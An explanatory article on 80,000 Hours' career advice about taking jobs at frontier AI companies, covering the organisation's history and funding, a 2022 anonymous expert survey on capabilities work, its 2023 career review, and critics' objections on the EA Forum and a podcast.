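# 80,000 Hours' advice on taking jobs at frontier AI companies

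## What 80,000 Hours is and why it advises on jobs at AI companies

80,000 Hours is a London nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. It thinks artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, possibly one that ends humanity, and it ranks that danger above every other problem. It also advises some of its readers to work at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It lists some of their vacancies on its public job board. Some people who share its fears about AI have argued with it over this, because these companies are building the technology it considers dangerous.

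### Origins, money and reach

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, and Benjamin Todd founded the organisation in 2011. Todd was a student puzzling over his own career when the two met, according to *80,000 Hours (YC S15) Helps Top Graduates Choose Careers That Matter*, a notice from Y Combinator, the start-up programme the group joined in 2015. MacAskill's website gives the founding month as October, while the EA Forum's entry *80,000 Hours* gives July and adds that the group was called High Impact Careers for its first year or so. The later name comes from multiplying forty hours a week by fifty weeks a year by forty years, the calculation that opens 80,000 Hours' *Why read this guide?*.

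The founders came from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. In its early years, 80,000 Hours strongly emphasised earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. According to the EA Forum account, it turned from around 2015 towards jobs that do good directly, in research, advocacy and policy. People who hope to do good through such jobs have to consider how the employer will use their work, whereas people earning to give can treat an employer mostly as a source of money.

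In its strategy statement, 80,000 Hours (2026) still counts itself part of the effective altruism world, but says it acts on its own views and aims at a much wider public, typically English-speaking students and professionals aged 18 to 45. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, more than named anything else (cited in 80,000 Hours, 2025).

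The organisation had received about £45 million in donations by January 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*. Over £20 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The next largest donor, who is anonymous, gave between £1 million and £2 million. Older texts call Coefficient Giving by its former name, Open Philanthropy, as an editor's note on its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, which 80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote to its review of these jobs. 80,000 Hours also states that it has accepted no corporate donations in exchange for promotion, which would rule out AI companies having donated to get a place on its job board.

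The advice reaches people through several channels. The website carries career reviews, each of which assesses one career path with its pros and cons and a recommendation. Advisers hold free one-to-one calls, a headhunting team sends lists of candidates to employers, and a podcast interviews researchers and policy people at length. The job board is a public list of vacancies that staff select. 80,000 Hours publishes yearly figures for most of these:

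| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits | 3,451,562 | 4,585,338 | 6,610,707 |
| Podcast listening hours | 128,881 | 275,194 | 374,880 |
| Newsletter subscribers at year end | 179,337 | 279,037 | 562,535 |
| Vacancies on the job board | 1,820 | 4,317 | 5,498 |
| Clicks on vacancies | 146,532 | 431,602 | 961,519 |
| Advising calls | 284 | 1,423 | 1,317 |

The organisation paid for some of this growth, spending $4.8 million on social media advertising and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years. It cut back after concluding that the adverts did not attract its most promising users cheaply enough. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports that website visits fell as a result.

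Hires matter more than clicks in a dispute about job listings. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who in 2024 got an opportunity they had found on its job board, and it suspects that its count misses up to two thirds of placements. It later surveyed 91 organisations and learned of about 181 further placements. Among the 45 that gave usable answers, people from the board made up roughly a fifth of the top candidates. This figure is rough, because it relies on employers' recollection and about half of those surveyed gave no usable answer, but it suggests that the board's listings affect who works where.

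### Why AI companies come into it

On episode 71 of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Todd described how the organisation wants people to choose a career. They first ask which global problems are most pressing and which of those to work on, then look for what is holding up progress on that problem, and then draw up a shortlist of careers. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by importance, tractability (how far extra effort would help) and neglectedness (how little effort the problem already gets).

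AI has topped that ranking since 2016. In April of that year 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) introduced a new profile of the problem and put total funding for research on the risks of superintelligent machines at well under $10 million a year. The problem was enormous if real, and hardly anyone was working on it. Ten years later 80,000 Hours still calls it neglected, with a few thousand people working on it. It expects that AI systems able to do most economically valuable thinking work will probably exist by 2040, a date it chose conservatively so that the statement would age well. In early 2025 it announced that it would put its proactive effort into AI because it thought that by 2030 companies might plausibly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks.

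This method leads 80,000 Hours to consider jobs at frontier AI companies. Its career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially rewritten in August 2024) says that a lot of important safety, governance and security work happens inside them. A researcher there may get stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators than one outside. But 80,000 Hours also believes the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies speed up the arrival of the systems it worries about. When it explained its change of strategy in 2025, it gave working at an AI company as an example of a role where a person could do "a large amount of accidental harm".

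Advising on these jobs is difficult because two readers with similar CVs may need opposite answers if one has an offer from a team that tests models for dangerous abilities and the other from a team that trains bigger models. Readers would still face the decision if 80,000 Hours gave no advice, since the companies pay very well and hire quickly.

### Writing about a job, advertising it and endorsing the employer

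80,000 Hours publishes advice on whether to take jobs at frontier AI companies, and it also lists vacancies at them. Critics have often accused it of endorsing the companies as well. Advice, job listings and endorsements are different things, but they are harder to tell apart here than a newspaper's article about a car, an advertisement for it and an award to its manufacturer.

A career review gives the case for and against a path, and need not recommend either taking or avoiding it. The recommendation at the top of the review of frontier AI companies is "it's complicated", so a reader who decides not to work at one has not ignored the advice.

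A job advertisement presents a specific vacancy to someone who may be ready to apply that day. 80,000 Hours describes its board as a curated list of "impactful or career-capital-building" opportunities, so every listing reflects some favourable judgement by the staff. That judgement concerns the job, which may be there because the work would reduce a risk or because a person would learn a lot from it. The listing note, a short text about the employer, may be only a few lines long, which leaves little room for doubts. For instance, 80,000 Hours' job-board page *Coefficient Giving* has two sentences describing the grantmaker and one disclosing that it is 80,000 Hours' largest funder.

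80,000 Hours holds that it can recommend a role without endorsing the employer. Endorsing the employer would mean endorsing the whole organisation, including its leaders, its plans, its effect on the world, and its sales team as much as its safety team. In its review of frontier AI companies, 80,000 Hours says that people in roles aimed at the biggest risks can do useful work "even if the company you're working for overall is making things more dangerous".

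That position is coherent, and most people already accept something like it about prison doctors, but it is harder to defend in practice. Unlike a newspaper's advertisements, the job board's listings are chosen for merit, which is why the board appeals to readers. A reader who finds a company there will reasonably take the listing as mild approval of the company. Until a change in 2025, the board encouraged this reading by highlighting the "top organisations" in different problem areas on its page on organisations.

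### The terms of the argument

Career capital is anything a person gains from a job that lets them do more good later. 80,000 Hours' *Our new series on building skills* (2024) breaks it into skills and knowledge, connections, credentials, character, and savings to live on. For example, a cook who wants to run a canteen for homeless people might first spend three years in a restaurant kitchen. She feeds no homeless people then, but she learns to serve two hundred meals a night and meets the suppliers she will need. 80,000 Hours believes that a few jobs do far more good than the rest and that career capital is one of the main ways to reach them, so it tells most young people to put building career capital first.

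Career capital makes a job at a frontier AI company attractive even to someone who doubts that the job itself does good, but it depends on having time to use that capital later. In February 2024, 80,000 Hours wrote that the choice to do a doctorate in machine learning should not depend much on when one expects transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A year later, it called AGI by 2030 plausible and suggested that readers consider shortening the time before their work has an effect. The two pieces of advice are in tension, because years of preparation are of little use if the work has to start before they are over. Character is also part of career capital, and it is the one part that a job can easily make worse.

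Replaceability is the claim that taking a job makes little difference because somebody else would have done it. If a bakery has forty good applicants for one counter job, customers get their bread whether or not any particular applicant takes it. The difference a person makes by taking a job is the gap between what they would do in it and what the next candidate would have done, plus whatever that candidate does instead. The gap depends on how the employer hires. If a company has ten fixed places and a hundred equally able applicants, it loses nothing when one of them stays away. If it hires everyone who clears its bar, it loses a whole worker, because nobody fills the missing person's place.

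People can use the replaceability argument to excuse nearly anything at an AI company, since the model would get built regardless. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher does less good than it appears, which people who use the argument to defend a harmful job tend to leave out. In its early years, 80,000 Hours taught readers to count only the good that would not have happened without them, but it now considers replaceability a fairly weak excuse for harmful work.

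Capabilities work mainly makes AI systems more powerful, for example by training larger models or finding more efficient ways to train them. Safety roles aim to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. They can include alignment research (getting AI systems to do what people intend), writing a company's policy on dangerous models, or testing models for dangerous abilities. Information security roles, which protect a company's models from theft, are closely related.

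Safety work can also speed up AI development, however, and reinforcement learning from human feedback is a well-known example. People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kinds of answers the raters prefer. Most researchers regard this as an alignment technique, but 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it has arguably sped up the whole field by making models more useful. A job title is therefore weak evidence of the job's effects. Many jobs also don't fit clearly into either safety or capabilities work. Recruiters and salespeople don't train models, but 80,000 Hours groups them with capabilities engineers because they help the company succeed and so help it build faster.

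### How it spoke of OpenAI and DeepMind before 2022

80,000 Hours showed little of this care when it presented such jobs a few years earlier. In July 2017 its research director, Robert Wiblin, interviewed Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017) had the subtitle "And how to train for a job developing AI at OpenAI or DeepMind", which doesn't mention making AI safe. Wiblin introduced OpenAI as one of the most elite groups of machine learning researchers, with a billion dollars at its disposal and the aim of building an AI smarter than humans.

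On the episode's page, 80,000 Hours suggested that readers test themselves by building a model from a recent paper and trying to get it working quickly. If they enjoyed that, they might enjoy AI research. It added that machine learning offered "excellent" openings elsewhere, including for readers who eventually chose not to do safety work, so a capabilities job could be a fallback for someone who had trained with safety in mind.

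80,000 Hours saw these interviews as part of its work on safety. On the page for its first episode, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, it said the conversation with Amodei was about technical safety work and called it essential for anyone considering a career in the field. Episode 23 featured Jan Leike, a research scientist at DeepMind who worked on making machine learning reliably beneficial. He advised people who wanted to join him there to study computer science and mathematics, publish a paper before applying for a doctorate, find a supervisor with plenty of time and go to the top conferences. The show notes described DeepMind as "the world's leading AI team".

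Staff write show notes to attract listeners, not to set out considered policy. OpenAI was also then a nonprofit that had publicly promised to spread the benefits of AI widely. Funding for safety research had been tiny until very recently, so a young researcher who wanted to do technical safety work had few employers to choose from. Even so, the 2017 subtitle advertised as a single goal what 80,000 Hours would later treat as two kinds of job, one of which it would advise many of its readers to avoid.

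## The expert survey on work that advances AI capabilities, before June 2023

80,000 Hours thought by 2022 that work advancing AI capabilities might do serious harm, and it asked people who knew the field whether its readers should take jobs that involve it. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* printed eleven answers in full, with minor edits. The article came out in October 2022 under Benjamin Hilton's name, according to *Conselhos anônimos* (2022), a Portuguese translation that kept the original byline. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, and one respondent refers to GPT-4 as a future model.

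80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to help prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to roles that also advance AI capabilities, or avoid them. It asked because safety and capabilities work overlap, and because many of the jobs where people can learn enough about AI to work on safety also advance capabilities. It chose the people it thought best informed on the issue, selecting ones it knew held a range of views. Half replied, and Perrin Walker read their answers aloud on 80k After Hours, the organization's second podcast.

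### How the eleven answers divide

The article numbers its respondents but does not tally their answers. Sorted by their final advice, five lean towards accepting such roles, four lean against, and two say it depends on the work or the person.

| Leaning | Respondent | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| For | Expert 1 | Take a junior technical job at an AI company if it suits you best |
| For | Expert 2 | Pursue safety research even where it overlaps with capabilities |
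| For | Expert 8 | Enter fields that look like capabilities if there are other good reasons to |
| For | Expert 10 | Accept the harm, which is usually small and easy to outweigh |
| For | Expert 11 | Join a large company if you can build trust between it, its rivals and the public |
| Depends | Expert 4 | Go to learn, if you keep friends who worry about AI; go to lobby only if you are senior |
| Depends | Expert 6 | Judge each project, and be cautious about work on the main obstacles to AGI |
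| Against | Expert 3 | Don't advance capabilities, and if you must, do it in private |
| Against | Expert 5 | Work only where nobody pushes the frontier or publishes advances |
| Against | Expert 7 | Be sceptical by default, with exceptions for a big payoff |
| Against | Expert 9 | Work on safety directly whenever possible |

Someone else could sort a few of these answers differently. Expert 2 defends only safety research that includes some capabilities work, which is very different from defending a job training bigger models. Expert 11 tells anyone who can't judge whether they are building trust to stay out of capabilities research.

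The five-to-four split is almost no evidence of what experts in general believe. 80,000 Hours picked people because they disagreed, so a different list of 22 could have reversed the result, and nobody knows what the half who didn't respond would have written. Anonymity also makes the answers harder to weigh, because readers can't tell which respondents are paid by an AI company or own shares in one. That matters because Expert 1 reports that people at these companies tend to believe alignment will be fairly easy, and guesses that motivated reasoning and conformity explain much of this belief. But without anonymity, an employee might not have been willing to write that.

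A panel like this is useful for showing which arguments informed people take seriously. Agreement among its members is also informative, because they were chosen for their differences. Experts 1 and 10 both favour taking the jobs, but Expert 1 wishes the companies would slow down and Expert 10 thinks faster progress is bad, all else equal. Experts 3, 5, 6 and 11 reach very different conclusions, but all think that keeping an advance private can reduce the harm it does. Experts 1 and 5 warn against work that generates excitement about what AI can do.

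80,000 Hours used the answers in its career review of jobs at these companies. The first version, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* (June 2023), drew on this survey and one follow-up. By the August 2024 rewrite, there had been two follow-ups. Neither version says how many people answered the follow-ups or what they replied, so outsiders can compare the review only with the first survey. The 2023 review repeats Expert 6's list of ways to make the training of large models more efficient almost word for word, including it among the work to avoid unless one feels "awesome" about the company. It also repeats Expert 10's remark that criticism carries more weight when it comes from a high performer.

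The panel could not settle the main question for 80,000 Hours, which judged for itself in 2023 that broadly advancing capabilities was "probably harmful" overall, though many junior roles might not be. In reaching that view, it weighed four opposing arguments, all of which appear in some form in the survey.

### One more researcher adds little

Expert 8 makes the only argument in the survey that tries to put a number on the harm. It rests on four premises:

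1. Companies already spend billions of dollars on capabilities and will spend more.
2. One extra person therefore hardly changes the pace.
3. That person may learn things that later help safety, lead a new area of safety research, or influence how a company behaves.
4. Getting powerful AI slightly sooner costs little safety today, compared with having people in better positions when the dangerous period comes.

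For the second premise, Expert 8 notes that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference, in 2021. If progress were proportional to headcount, one more person would bring it forward by 1/6,000 of a year, or about 1.5 hours, for each year worked.

Six thousand is probably too many, because NeurIPS authors work on all sorts of problems, and Expert 6 would not count most academic machine learning as work on the obstacles to AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 people do the research that determines how fast AI advances. An extra person would then bring progress forward by about 17.5 hours a year.

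Everyone working on safety loses those 17.5 hours at once. If there are 300 of them (another illustrative number), the total loss is 0.6 of a year of one researcher's work, or about seven months. With 6,000 in place of 500, it is about 18 days. On the less favourable assumption, someone who spends a year on capabilities has to do an extra seven months of safety work later to offset the loss. A person who learns a lot and really does switch to safety could manage that, but by a much smaller margin than if the figure were 1 in 6,000.

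Proportionality also implies that researchers are interchangeable. Expert 9 objects that AI talent is extremely concentrated, and that the best researchers and engineers are each responsible for a large amount of total progress. Someone who does ten times as much as the average member of the 500 brings progress forward by about a week a year, and the people frontier companies want to hire are unlikely to be average conference authors. A headcount also leaves out researchers' effects on everyone else. Other people can build on a published result, and an impressive result can lead investors to pay for larger training runs, which Expert 6 lists as a separate way for capabilities work to bring AGI closer.

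Other omissions could instead lead to overstating how much a new researcher speeds up progress. If researchers are short of computing power, a new colleague mostly competes for the same chips, so progress rises by less than their share of the headcount. And if the company would have filled the post anyway, taking the job doesn't increase the headcount.

The third premise seems weaker to me than the arithmetic, and much of the evidence against that premise comes from respondents who favour these jobs.

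Expert 1 warns of staying in a comfortable capabilities job, being promoted repeatedly, and never getting round to the core safety work. Expert 4 would not be surprised to hear of someone who joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, made friends among the researchers, and came to think the risk was overblown without hearing any argument that would have convinced them before. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the EA Forum, adds that a company may bar its staff from taking alignment insights elsewhere. It also says that one extra researcher inside a company is unlikely to improve the odds much. People who argue that their capabilities work is too small a contribution to do harm have to explain why their safety work would make a difference. The best reply is that safety is a much smaller field, so one person is a larger share of it.

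Expert 8 says that the argument does not apply to "big actors, like significant labs or funders". It works only because an individual's share is tiny. A funder that pays for another 50 researchers in a field of 500 brings progress forward by more than a month every year, and its decisions also influence what other funders do.

80,000 Hours advises thousands of people, though it is neither a lab nor a funder. If its advice sent 50 readers into capabilities jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty, the effect would be the same month a year. So the argument might justify one reader accepting an offer but not 80,000 Hours recommending that readers accept such offers.

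In the current review, 80,000 Hours quotes the calculation in a footnote and says it is wary of this kind of reasoning because people can use it to justify unethical actions. It generally recommends trying hard to build the same career capital elsewhere. But it also thinks the argument has some merit, and that it would be too dogmatic to rule out ever doing harm as part of a plan to do more good.

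### The blurred line between safety and capabilities

Experts 2, 6 and 8 doubt that a reader can simply choose work that advances safety and not capabilities. Expert 8 lists interpretability (working out how a model works internally), robustness, and the alignment of present-day models as areas that plausibly advance both. Expert 2 adds amplification, a family of methods that use AI systems to help people supervise more capable ones, and thinks a complete solution will need research that advances both. Expert 8 says that even work that improves only safety can backfire if it hides signs of a later problem or encourages a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

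Expert 8 recalls that several years before the survey, safety researchers saw interpretability as peripheral, but by 2022 many regarded it as a valuable long-term bet. Other work that looks like capabilities research today might also come to be seen as valuable for safety. On this argument, if nobody can predict which work will, people worried about AI should spread out across machine learning instead of concentrating in the few areas that currently count as safety.

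Expert 9 accepts that alignment and capabilities work overlap, but says that capabilities work rarely helps alignment, and then only by accident, whereas much of the most promising alignment work also advances capabilities. If that is right, the overlap is a good reason to tolerate side effects from alignment research, but not to join a team whose purpose is to build stronger models. A poor record of predicting which research will be useful doesn't favour capabilities work in particular either, because it leaves the benefit of that work uncertain while the acceleration is fairly predictable.

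Expert 6 thinks the label "capabilities" reveals little about whether a project is good or bad, but says that making it more efficient to train large models that understand the world is likely to bring AGI closer. Expert 6 advises against such work unless it has a clear benefit for alignment or careful safeguards, even when it would be good for a person's career, and gives much more relaxed advice to students and people applying machine learning to practical problems. This seems the most usable answer in the survey because it is based on what a project would do and who would see the results, and an applicant can try to find out both before accepting a job.

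### Hardware overhang

Some respondents think faster progress could be beneficial, whereas the arguments so far treat it as a harm that something else may outweigh. But by Expert 8's calculation, one person speeds up AI by an hour and a half, so their contribution would do little good even if faster progress is beneficial.

A hardware overhang is computing power that builds up while AI progress is slow and allows a sudden jump later. The argument for avoiding one starts from the premise that the world's stock of chips will keep growing whether or not AI researchers make progress. If researchers hold back for several years and somebody then discovers how to build much more powerful systems, that person can immediately run the method on a huge stock of hardware. Models would quickly go from harmless to dangerous, leaving little time to study those in between. Moving faster now would use the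 hardware as it arrives and make later progress more gradual.

Expert 6 makes the same argument about money. If companies spend more on training large models now, they have less room to increase spending suddenly when AGI is near. The world would then have more time with models just short of AGI, which would draw attention to alignment, make it easier to test ideas experimentally, and let institutions adapt.

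The premise about chips is doubtful. AI companies buy chips because their models are improving, and manufacturers expand because the companies buy. Slower progress would therefore probably also mean fewer chips and a smaller overhang. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI has defended rapid development and release as a way to let society adapt gradually, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, pursued large ventures to increase the supply of computing power. Those ventures would undo the benefit of gradual adaptation. 80,000 Hours thinks this casts doubt on Altman's sincerity but doesn't refute the general argument. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't support taking jobs designing better AI chips, which would add to the overhang.

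Expert 6 also concedes that spending more on large models usually involves some of the efficiency work that brings AGI closer, and that plenty of alignment research doesn't need the most capable models. Expert 3 gives an example, with invented numbers, of how safety research can go faster with better models and still suffer from getting them early. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and humanity has only 5 years between the invention of AGI and disaster. Researchers can solve half the problem in those 5 years, but the other half takes 10 years of work beforehand, so anyone who brings AGI forward takes away time that researchers need.

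### A careful company in the lead

The last argument is that a careful company in the lead may keep careless ones out. It might share safety techniques, set standards, buy up rivals, or persuade governments to act. Expert 4 says one point in favour of speed is that fewer organisations would be building AGI at the critical time if it came sooner. The argument supports taking a job at a leading company only if that company is distinctly more careful than the rest, its lead gives it the power to restrain them, and helping it does not make them go faster.

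Expert 11 gives an unusual version of the argument, in which trust matters more than any one company's lead. On this view, most of the risk that people can affect depends on whether the first two to five companies to develop transformative AI can deal with one another in good faith and agree on norms that stop many smaller companies from forming and acting rashly. Expert 11 suggests a unit for this, the "1% good-faith-contribution", which an employee makes by honestly causing one major company to lower by 1% its estimate of the chance that a rival would turn on it after reaching transformative AI first. A tenth of that might be too little to justify a capabilities job, and ten times that would be more than enough. It is hard to see how an employee could measure this, but the standard is clearly demanding, since most junior engineers have no influence over what one company believes about another.

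Expert 9 calls people who speed up AI on behalf of "friendly" companies "extremely irresponsible". Staff at every leading company can tell themselves that theirs is the careful one, and if they all act on that belief, the result is a race. 80,000 Hours could not say in 2023 which company was the careful one. Some of the people it consulted had strong opinions about which was best, but they disagreed substantially.

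80,000 Hours thinks one company's progress might also speed up its rivals, through leaks, shared findings and the pressure to keep up. But it notes that companies compete for the same chips, staff and investment, so a gain for one can slow the others. Expert 3's more basic worry about relying on careful companies is that if several teams each believe they can recognise an unsafe system and hold it back, the outcome depends on whichever team is most overoptimistic. Putting the most careful team ahead does not stop the overoptimistic one from releasing its system.

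## The first review of June 2023 and its case for non-safety jobs

Hilton drew on the survey for the career review that 80,000 Hours published in June 2023. He posted a lightly edited version on the EA Forum as "Should you work at a leading AI lab? (including in non-safety roles)". Most of the later objections concern the non-safety roles.

80,000 Hours already described its recommendation as "it's complicated". It thought some readers could do more good at one of these companies than anywhere else, but that some of the jobs might be very harmful for some people to take. The advantages it listed were the chance to reduce risks from AI, some of the best career capital in the field, and possible influence over the company's approach to governance and security. The disadvantages were the difficulty of getting hired, the risk of helping to build harmful systems, and the stress of continually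 checking whether one's job was doing harm.

The text had changed little by May 2024. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, the version then on the website, made the same argument and differed mainly in using "company" instead of "lab". That month, 80,000 Hours decided to update it because events since publication had made the organization more concerned about working for these companies.

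### Which companies, jobs and people

Hilton thought a careful company at the front of the field could be crucial to preventing a catastrophe. It could use early, safe systems for safety research and information security, test for dangers, and warn others about them. A careless or unlucky company could generate hype, draw reckless competitors into the field, or build the system that causes the catastrophe. Hilton compared the task to walking a tightrope, because to do good a company would have to stay near the front and still put enough effort into safety.

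He found both possibilities encouraging. If the company is a force for good, it may be a very good place to work, and if it is a force for harm, someone inside may be able to reduce the risk. The second argument works for a person on a safety team, but not for an engineer who adds to the harm by helping a harmful company train its models faster.

Hilton thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety" and took existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) more seriously than other companies did. He would not recommend one over another. He thought Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia were worth considering because they needed more staff who cared about safety, and that plenty of start-ups were good for career capital. But he guessed that all of these were worse choices for most readers, since they had no teams working on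 existential safety. That ranking doesn't fit well with his case for non-safety jobs, because someone who mainly wants to learn can avoid the main drawback by joining a start-up that isn't advancing dangerous capabilities.

He favoured information security and safety roles, including working out what the company should ask governments for. He guessed that marketing, commercialisation and fundraising were somewhat likely to be harmful, and grouped them with the work on training efficiency that Expert 6 had warned about. He gave no rule for the many jobs in between, such as engineers who maintain internal tools. He told readers in any job to think about how the company would disclose their work, speak up when uncomfortable, consult others before accepting, and keep spending time with people who worry about AI.

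He wanted applicants to understand the risks very well and to be comfortable making quick, morally ambiguous decisions. Anyone who hoped to change colleagues' minds would also need very good social skills. He advised against these jobs for people who can't follow strict security practices, people who couldn't afford or bear to leave, and people more sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. Taken literally, the last condition excludes about half of all people, and those who are easily swayed by the views around them may not realize it.

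### The career-capital argument, step by step

Hilton thought that for people early in their careers, what they gain from such a job usually matters more than what they do in it. His argument for non-safety jobs runs roughly as follows:

1. Leading AI companies are among the best places to learn about AI, and they also provide contacts and an impressive credential.
2. With these, a person can do much more to reduce the risk later.
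3. A beginner has little effect in the meantime, good or bad.
4. After some years at the company, the person still cares about the risk.
5. The person then moves to work that reduces it.
6. So for some people a non-safety job is the best first step.

He argued directly that people would learn from working in non-safety jobs, that what they learned would be valuable later, and that their work would do little harm. He presented two risks for the reader to manage, which were that their values might change and that they might fail to move on.

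The claim about learning is plausible but rests on general impressions. Hilton argued that people learn a great deal on any high-performing team and that these companies have excellent reputations. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* adds that they have plenty of money and do some of the best empirical safety research in the world. But those advantages mostly help researchers, especially safety researchers. Someone who builds a billing system at OpenAI learns about billing systems rather than safety research. And because these jobs are extremely hard to get, the people who get them tend to be skilled already and to have other good offers. Hilton told readers to compare the job with alternatives such as a doctorate.

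How much the learning helps later depends on what safety work requires. In the comments under the post by 80,000 Hours, Hilton guessed that much of knowing how to do alignment is being very good at machine learning, which would mean the skills carry over well. Yonatan, the commenter he was answering, meant the ability to judge which research directions make sense, rather than to apply one's engineering to somebody else's plan. A capabilities job teaches the engineering, but there is no obvious reason why it would teach that judgement.

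Hilton claimed that beginners do little harm, but in the same sentence he said that they do little good either. He also suggested that an employee could become part of the company's "conscience", but a person too junior to do damage is probably too junior for that as well. As people are promoted, their experience becomes valuable to a safety team, but they also become more useful to the capabilities team they are on. The claim that they do little harm therefore stops applying at about the time their career capital starts to be worth something.

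80,000 Hours repeated Expert 4's worry that new colleagues can change a person's mind without good arguments. Hilton replied that this was less of a worry because the companies were growing more concerned about the risks. Greater concern makes newcomers less likely to absorb indifference from colleagues, but it doesn't protect them from the influence of colleagues who take the danger seriously and believe their own company is handling it well.

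The person then has to leave or change teams. Hilton advised readers to have six to twelve months of living costs in savings and to keep asking themselves whether they could still switch. He gave no figure for how many people switch. According to *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, frontier companies strongly select against research that doesn't help them build AI that improves itself, so a company may also have few safety posts.

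The case for a capabilities job depends heavily on the chance of moving to safety work later, as an invented example shows. A graduate can spend three years in a capabilities job or on a doctorate, and then has ten years to work on safety. Suppose the doctorate would certainly lead to safety work, and the company job would make her 30% more productive than the doctorate would. If she moved from the company to safety, she would do the equivalent of 13 years' work instead of 10. Even if her time at the company did no harm, she would need a 77% chance of moving for the job to be the better choice (10 divided by 13). If each year of capabilities work cancelled out seven months of safety work, the less favourable estimate derived from Expert 8's calculation, she would need a chance of about 90%.

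The 90% falls under more generous assumptions. It would be 75% if only 80% of such doctorates led to safety work, or 59% if the doctorate were still a sure route but the job instead doubled her productivity. But in all these cases the chance that she moves matters more than the exact amount of harm she does first, and nobody has offered any data on that chance.

The conclusion that such a job *can* be the best step for *some* people still holds, because it requires only that a few people learn fast, keep their views and leave on time. It is much harder to say how readers could tell whether they are among those few.

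Hilton also asked whether it might be wrong to take a seriously harmful job even when the benefits outweigh the harm. He was unsure how capabilities jobs fit into 80,000 Hours' general advice on that question, partly because in many value systems failing to prevent a catastrophe is about as bad as causing one. He guessed that 80,000 Hours should sometimes recommend jobs that could harmfully advance capabilities, though "we could easily change our minds on this".

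### Objections on the EA Forum

Greg Colbourn opened the sharpest exchange under the EA Forum post by comparing its title to asking whether to work at a leading oil company, "including in non-renewables roles", or on the Manhattan Project after a physicist had put the chance of the first bomb igniting the atmosphere at 10%. He thought effective altruists had already helped the companies with safetywashing (presenting work as AI safety when it does little to reduce risk). He thought effective altruists would have more influence from outside the companies, through governance work, lobbying and public campaigns.

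Hilton replied to Colbourn's comment on the 80,000 Hours post by arguing that AI companies differ from those that burn oil or develop nuclear weapons. He said those activities are harmful in a broad sense, whereas it is "pretty unclear" whether advances in AI capabilities are, and that a careful AI company might greatly reduce existential risk. Colbourn answered that the companies ought to show that this is possible, since the technology seemed to him fundamentally uncontrollable.

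Hilton's reply is weaker than the review he was defending. He had written in the review that broadly advancing capabilities was probably harmful, and anyone who accepts that already accepts much of Colbourn's comparison with the oil industry. The remaining difference is the hope that an AI company will be careful, which has no real equivalent in oil. That hope is a good reason to look closely at particular companies, but Hilton had declined to choose between them.

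Another commenter raised the same gap. The review advised people to avoid certain jobs unless they felt very good about the company, so the choice of company mattered a great deal, and the commenter thought 80,000 Hours was well placed to have an opinion on it. Hilton said he had no confident view but agreed that one would be useful. This left the hardest judgement to readers, most of whom knew less about the companies than he did.

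The commenter also asked whether it was harmful to encourage many people to join rival teams if the aim was for the whole field to go slowly. Nobody in the thread answered. One of Hilton's arguments for faster progress was that it could keep less cautious projects out, but 80,000 Hours was sending people to several competing companies. The objection is stronger against the advice than against any one reader's decision, because a single engineer might help a careful company stay ahead, while engineers spread over three rivals give none of them a longer lead.

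Yonatan asked about a plan he often heard: join a top company as an engineer, build skills, and push the company towards safe decisions when possible. Hilton called this reasonable for many people and many roles, mainly because of the skills, but was more sceptical about influencing the company's decisions. This is the plainest statement of his position, and it bases the case for such jobs almost entirely on career capital.

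The argument resumed in February 2024, when Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, opposed taking even the safety jobs. Hilton replied that working at these companies could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", and referred to his review. Remmelt then went through the review passage by passage. He noted that 80,000 Hours "thinks" a careful company could be a huge force for good but only "guesses" that slower progress would be better. He read the section on career capital as advice to gain prestige and connections in the hope of improving things later. He also disputed Hilton's guess that many of the top companies would lobby for measures that reduce existential risk, saying that technology companies generally lobby to open markets and avoid restrictions.

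The point about wording is weak, since "could be" is also a hedge. The point about lobbying is stronger, because Hilton gave no evidence for his guess, which may make policy jobs at the companies look better than they are. Remmelt did find the advice on limiting the downsides "thoughtful and reasonable".

### Mowshowitz's objection

In 2024, 80,000 Hours released a long podcast interview with Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the review who writes a detailed newsletter on AI developments. In the episode, *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, Wiblin asked whether people worried about AI should work at the companies. Mowshowitz said he felt very strongly that 80,000 Hours' guidelines were wrong.

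He did not object to safety jobs, provided the applicant has checked that the company does real safety work and that the work won't end up advancing capabilities. He would even consider other positions at Anthropic, for someone who investigates the company first and will quit if asked to do something bad. He rejected building frontier models at OpenAI or DeepMind to gain career capital or have a good influence. He called that position "indefensible and insane" for anyone who shares his view of the danger.

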